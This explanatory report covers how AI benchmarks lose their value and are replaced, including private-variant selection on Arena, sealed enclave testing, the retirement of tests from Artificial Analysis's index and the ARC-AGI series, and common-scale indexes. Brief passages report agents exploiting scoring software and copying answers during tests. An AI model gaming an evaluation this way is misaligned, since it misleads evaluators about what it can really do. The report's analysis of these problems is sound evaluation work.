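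Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was much wider than one model. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the months before Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 open models together had received less than a third. Developers can train on this data, and in one of the paper's experiments doing so more than doubled a model's win rate on a related automatic test. Some of the researchers came from universities, but several worked at Cohere, whose own models Arena ranks, so they had an interest in the complaint.

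Reporting only the best of several results inflates a model's rating. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1300, and each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Chance gives each result a standard error of about 11 points. The best of the ten will score about 1317 on average, so the developer can announce a 17-point gain without having improved the model. In practice, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model and got ratings 17 points apart.

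Real variants differ, and Arena's defence depends on this. If the ten variants' true ratings are spread around 1300 with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best-scoring one will reach about 1335. Of those 35 points, about 27 are a real advantage and 8 are luck. Arena replied to the paper that private testing lets developers learn which version people prefer, that any developer could ask for it, and that new votes after the release correct a lucky start. In the example, new votes would remove the 8 points that came from luck.

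They would not remove the other 27, and whether those are fair depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. Arena's voters do prefer that variant. But the developer chose it from ten because it pleased these particular voters, who may reward a cheerful tone or a long answer. The leaderboard then compares it with the model of a competitor that had only one entry and could not select this way.

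Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to limit the number of private variants and publish every variant's score. After the Llama 4 episode, Arena tightened its policy to prevent similar confusion and began adjusting ratings for length and formatting by default. It said it was open to changing how it distributed votes among models, but it refused to publish scores for models that the public can't use. Arena could instead print next to each rating how many variants the developer had tried. Readers could then allow for the selection of the best variant, and developers wouldn't have to reveal unreleased products.

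### Testing where neither side can read the other's secrets

ARC Prize's agreements and Arena's policies both depend on companies keeping their word. Engineers have been working on a way to run tests that requires less trust. The test would run inside a chip's secure enclave, a sealed area whose contents are encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them.

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that runs the model on the questions and marks the answers.
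2. The chip produces a signed statement of exactly which program it has loaded. Each side checks this against the agreed version.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the tester sends the encrypted questions. Each releases its key only to the program they have checked.
4. The program runs the test and lets nothing out except the agreed results, such as a score.

The developer never sees the questions and the tester never gets the model. ARC Prize would not have to ask anyone to delete its games, and Anthropic could not have stored them. The chip's statement can also include a fingerprint of the model, so an auditor could later check whether the tested version was the one released, which would have caught the switch with Llama 4.

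OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this on Nvidia chips with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using public stand-ins for both the secret model and the secret questions. The trial was evidence that the steps work together, but not that they work for a leading model, which runs on many chips at once and uses software that its developer also wants to protect.

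Both sides still have to trust the chip maker's security, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from earlier secure chips. A sealed test is also hard to audit. Agents have exploited weaknesses in scoring software, and testers usually discover this by reading the agent's logs. If only a score leaves the enclave, nobody can tell whether the agent got it that way, but if the logs leave too, they may contain the questions. The two sides could let only the tester read the logs, provided the developer accepts that they also reveal its model's reasoning.

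Secure hardware would not have resolved the argument about Astra either. Before sealing anything, ARC Prize and OpenAI would still have had to choose whether the agreed program in the first step would keep the model's reasoning between moves or discard it.

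## Retiring a benchmark and designing its replacement

Nobody has the authority to retire an AI benchmark. Its maker can stop updating it, a developer can stop reporting it and an evaluator can stop running it, but none of them can make the others follow. For example, Vals AI no longer runs the science test GPQA Diamond on new models, Artificial Analysis runs it but leaves it out of its main index, and CAISI was still using it in April 2026 to compare DeepSeek with American models.

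### Grounds for retirement

People usually drop a benchmark from a ranking because it no longer separates the leading models, but it may still separate weaker ones. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in its series, ARC Prize lists five models from three companies at exactly 98.5%, Reflection's Beam 1.0 at 74.0%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 22.7%. Someone choosing among small, cheap models could still use this test, although it can't show which of the top five is best.

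Contamination is a good reason to retire a benchmark only if it changed the scores. If agents copy answers during the test, the benchmark's maker can block the source and keep the items, as Scale AI did with SWE-Bench Pro. If models learned the answers in training, only new items will help.

Faulty items matter more as scores approach the noise ceiling. If 10% of a test's items are faulty, the ceiling is about 90%. Repairs can wait when the best model scores 70%, because there are about 20 points left to measure, but at 88% only about two points are left. OpenAI withdrew its support from two coding tests partly for this reason. After Scale AI repaired the second test, the best model scored 99.4% on it, which showed that the test was saturated.

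A maker can also set a benchmark's retirement date in advance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announced that 2026 would be the test's last year in an official contest, and that the top score would win the grand prize. A fixed date protects the maker from the suspicion that it dropped a test because it disliked which model was winning. However, the date may come long before or after the test stops being useful.

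Different kinds of organisation have decided to retire benchmarks. GLUE's makers replaced their own test, developers stopped reporting MMLU, and publishers of combined rankings have replaced tests written by others. These publishers leave the best record of their choices.

### Artificial Analysis's changing index

Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its Intelligence Index five times in 2026. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine.

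| Test | What the model does | Maker | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Tasks from business projects lasting several weeks | Artificial Analysis | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | Zapier, adapted | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | Surge AI | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes a project maintainer would accept | Cognition | 15% |
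| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work on a command line | Stanford, the Laude Institute and volunteers | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks on a command line | Stanford and partners | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | An academic team | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with a penalty for wrong guesses | Artificial Analysis | 15% |
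| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 10% |

Artificial Analysis also keeps a legacy list of 14 tests that it has retired, replaced or removed, with the method for each. The next table shows which tests have left the main index since August 2025.

| Left the index | Tests | Reason or replacement |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, a newer math contest, came in |
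| January 2026 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | Top models had mastered them |
| June 2026 | IFBench (following instructions) | No longer separated the leading models |
| June 2026 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Harder, more robust successors |
| September 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Saturated |
| September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA |
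| October 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | Cleaned or harder versions of each |
| October 2026 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | The version history gives no reason |

The reason given for most of these decisions is that the leading models' scores had become too close together. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench for this reason in June but promised to keep running it on new models. It does the same for GPQA Diamond, τ³-Banking and its version of GDPval. This is a sensible compromise because new scores can still be compared with earlier ones.

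Retirement also comes quickly. τ³-Banking, which tests customer service for a bank, spent about three months in the index. AIME 2025 spent five.

Some benchmarks were repaired instead of replaced. Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removing saturated questions and the 600 it had published, and correcting ambiguous or wrong ones. For CritPt, it dropped the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. A model that solved 42 of the 70, including those 30, would fall from 60% to 30%. The seven models' ranking relative to each other doesn't change, since all had perfect marks on the dropped problems. A weaker newcomer gains slightly relative to them, because its failures on those problems no longer count.

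Whoever runs an index also chooses when to change it. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained on September 4 that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but then decided that models were moving too fast to wait for version 5 and brought some changes forward. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra the day before. Waiting would have meant judging Astra partly on a saturated test, but changing the index that day also changed how the launch looked. Artificial Analysis also has a stake in the index's content, since the same update removed GPQA and gave 15% of the index to AA-Briefcase, which it built.

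Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis benchmark can't be compared. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 in June and, as Artificial Analysis reported, 50 on version 4.3 in September. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5.

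The change to version 5 also affected comparisons between groups of models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12. Much of this increase may come from the new tests. Private or held-out tests now carry 60% of the weight, up from 20% in version 4.1, and open-weight models may have been better prepared for the public tests. They may also be weaker at the longer tasks that were added.

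### The ARC-AGI series

ARC Prize replaces its own test. François Chollet published the first version, a set of puzzles, in 2019. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. The dates below come mainly from ARC Prize's list of announcements.

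| Version | Launch | What changed | Time until top models did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | The original grid puzzles | About five years, until OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 24, 2025 | The same format with more complex rules | Under 19 months, with scores above 90% by October 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 25, 2026 | Games with no stated rules or goal | About five months with a harness suited to the model |
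| ARC-AGI-4 | Planned for early 2027 | Tasks that call for new ideas | |

Five leading models score between 91.3% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On a set of 120 tasks, the gap between the first and fifth models is about 1.4 standard errors, too small to show that the first is better. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score with ARC Prize's standard harness is still only about 80%.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* why they changed the format. They believed models were doing well on the private grid puzzles partly because these resembled the public ones, and they couldn't measure how much the resemblance helped. A third set of grid puzzles would have had the same problem.

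They also treat replacement as a method of measurement. Chollet would take it as a sign of artificial general intelligence if nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, how hard it is to find the next test is evidence about AI progress. The drawback is that the makers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on each version start near zero by design. A fall from 80% on one version to 1% on the next shows only that they found such tasks.

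ARC-AGI-2 ended with the competition results released on December 4, 2026. In 2025, the winning system scored 24.03% on the private set, and ARC Prize did not award the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target this time. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms Chen's score and grand prize win. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize. Across both contests, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions, more than six times the 2025 total.

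These scores are better evidence than a closed model's 95.8%, because the private puzzles never reached a developer's servers. The systems are also small. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours.

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are now weaker evidence of general reasoning. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices, including compressing the model, managing its memory and training it on recordings of its own attempts. Chollet and colleagues had predicted in January that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly an engineering problem. If so, a high score now partly reflects how much work a team has put into this kind of puzzle, which is a reason to replace the test even if scores still differed.

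### Carrying scores across retired tests

When every few months bring new tests, someone who wants to follow progress over several years needs a common scale. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index for this purpose along with version 5. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from all the available scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

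C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. This is the method CAISI used to compare DeepSeek with its rivals, but applied to whole benchmarks and with the slope α added. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores together, then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

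The method works because some models have scores on both an old test and its successor. In this invented example, α is 0.1 for both tests and the old test's difficulty is known to be 120.

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 50% | not run | 120 |
| B | 88% | 38% | 140 |
| C (newest) | not run | 82% | 160 |

1. Model A scores 50% on the old test, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, 120.
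2. Model B's 88% on the old test gives it an ability of 140.
3. A model with an ability of 140 scores 38% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is 145.
4. Model C's 82% on the new test gives it an ability of 160.

Models A and C are now on one scale, although they never took the same test. Evaluators can drop the old test from the rankings and still use its scores to compare newer models with older ones.

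Any errors in the scores carry over into the estimates. Suppose leaked answers had raised B's score on the old test from 88% to 95%. B's ability would be estimated at about 149, the new test's difficulty at 154 and C's ability at 169, which is nine points higher than without the leak, even though C never took the old test. A real index has many models and tests, which reduces the effect of such errors but doesn't eliminate it.

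Faulty items cause the opposite problem. If 5% of the old test's items are impossible, no model can legitimately score above 95%, and the formula would give even a perfect model an ability of about 149. Scores near the top are also imprecise. In the example, a rise from 98.2% to 99.2% adds eight points of ability, compared with less than half a point for a rise from 50% to 51%. A maker who plans to retire a test should therefore run both the old test and the new one on several models whose scores on each are far from 0% and 100%.

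The formula also can't correct for what the benchmarks leave out. Like CAISI's version, it gives each model a single ability score, which depends on how many tests of each kind Epoch AI includes. Two models that tie on the index can therefore differ widely on other tasks, as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did on Epoch AI's own office tasks. And if every test in the index saturates, the formula can't place the next model on the scale.

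### Tasks that can grow

Benchmark designers can delay saturation by choosing a kind of task with no fixed upper limit. In MirrorCode, a model rebuilds a program from its documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read. The makers can always choose a larger program. On the Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski described a range from ten-line utilities to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

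Before the release, the largest program that models had definitely rebuilt was a converter for the text format Markdown, whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed that rebuilding it would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. The best models made substantial progress on the hardest targets, such as Apple's programming language Pkl (roughly 100,000 lines), but had not finished within a billion tokens. He thought they would probably finish with more tokens. METR's latest time horizons suggest that newer models can handle considerably longer tasks.

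Running such a test is expensive. If one attempt at one program uses a billion tokens at $1 per million, it costs $1,000, and a fair comparison needs several attempts by every model. A low score may then reflect the budget instead of the model's ability.

MirrorCode's main weakness is that the model always knows exactly what the program should do. Making the program larger tests persistence and organisation, and perhaps the ability to design a large, coherent system, but it doesn't test whether a model can decide what to build. Adamczewski cares less about when MirrorCode saturates than about how large a precisely specified job AI can complete. Job size is a good way to report results on such a test, because "16,000 lines" is easier to interpret than a percentage of tasks.

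### Problems that nobody has solved

The problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolved, so the benchmark starts with no answers that could leak. Each contributing mathematician writes the program that checks solutions to their own problem. A solution would be valuable regardless of what it shows about the model. Greg Burnham sees this as an advantage over most tests, because nobody has to argue about whether success would carry over to real research.

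One disadvantage of testing models on unsolved problems is that nobody knows how hard the problems are. A problem may need a deep new idea or just more attention than anyone has given it. Such a test also provides little information about models that solve none of the problems, and only one solution to each problem can be the first.

AI systems have been solving famous problems quickly. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that the proof comes with formalized arguments and extends to the generalized hypothesis. Faisal also cites OpenAI's proof on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving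 fluids. ARC Prize's organisers see these results as a sign that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has stated them formally.

A benchmark maker can therefore no longer assume that a problem is safe because generations of mathematicians failed to solve it. Well-known unsolved questions that a maker could copy into a test are becoming scarce. Solving one usually raises others, but makers have to find these new questions, which was already the bottleneck for Open Problems. Formal proof-checking software may help because it can check a complete proof, not just a number or an example. Someone still has to translate the question correctly into the software's language, or a model could prove something easier than intended.

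### Questions that keep changing

A third design replaces the questions before models can learn them. LiveCodeBench takes problems from the programming sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each appeared, so testers can use only those published after a model's training ended. LiveBench regularly replaces questions in several subjects. These tests cost less than paying experts to write new questions, since much of the material already exists.

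New questions prevent leaks, but they don't get harder as models improve. Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro from its index in January because, according to VentureBeat, leading models were so capable that traditional tests no longer distinguished them. It also replaced the 2024 problems from the AIME contest with the 2025 ones in August 2025, then dropped those five months later. Akhtar and colleagues found that LiveBench's top models also had similar scores, though these were well below full marks.

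Renewing the questions also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If a model scores 75% in March and its successor scores 78% in September, the successor may be better or the September questions may be easier. To find out which, the tester has to rerun the older model on the September questions, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn it.

Forecasting questions offer stronger protection because nobody knows the answers when the test is given. A model might estimate an 80% chance that a law will pass by June. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The model's penalty is then 0.04 if the law passes and 0.64 if it doesn't. The questions take little work to write, and later events determine the answers.

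If a forecasting question takes three months to resolve, the developer may have already replaced the model being tested. Luck also affects the results, and many questions may depend on the same event. One market crash could make a model wrong on fifty questions about different companies' share prices, so those questions provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated ones. No one knows the best possible score either, because some events are unpredictable.

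Burnham suggests testing AI models in contests that already have human judges. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the organisers write new problems every year and two judges mark each solution against a detailed rubric. Google submitted its model's solutions anonymously, and they went through the same marking process as the students'. Burnham proposes using short-story competitions in a similar way, and Adamczewski proposes using academic peer review, where AI companies could pay for the reviewers' time. Human judges can assess work that programs can't mark, but many reviewers are already overloaded, and an annual contest can't test a model on the day it comes out.

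### Small tests early or polished tests late

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests meant to be hard for years now saturate in months. Building such tests can take longer. ARC Prize had released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 by August 2025 and launched the full test in March 2026. By that September, Astra had scored near the top of the scale with the adapted harness.

Releasing a small test early costs little and can keep the maker from wasting that effort, but its results are rough. With 20 items and scores near 50%, two models must differ by about 31 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Twenty items are still enough to show whether models can do a kind of task at all. If models mostly succeed, the maker can stop there. If they mostly fail, the maker has a reason to pay for several hundred items and for experts to check them.

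A rushed test is most likely to go wrong at the checking stage. GPQA is the best argument for patience, because careful expert checks helped it last about two years. But careful work doesn't guarantee a long life or correct answers. FrontierMath was also a large, expert-written project, and Epoch AI later had to correct or remove 42% of its problems.

More people can speed up some of the work. Many mathematicians can write open problems at the same time, and MirrorCode could have used more engineers. Adamczewski was less sure that a team of 20 would gain as much from growing to 50 or 100.

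AI also helps with part of the work. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code for an Epoch AI benchmark of chess puzzles, while Burnham looked at the puzzles and pointed out what they lacked. Even if Adamczewski is right that AI doubles his pace, a whole project speeds up less. If half of a six-month project is engineering and AI halves the time for that half, the project still takes four and a half months.

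Choosing the tasks remains the hardest part of benchmark design to hand over to AI. Burnham and Adamczewski both found that models were poor at choosing problems, although newer ones made better suggestions and could keep producing ideas for a person to choose from. Burnham guessed that it would be six months to three years before someone could simply ask an AI system for a benchmark in a given field, and leaned towards the longer estimate.
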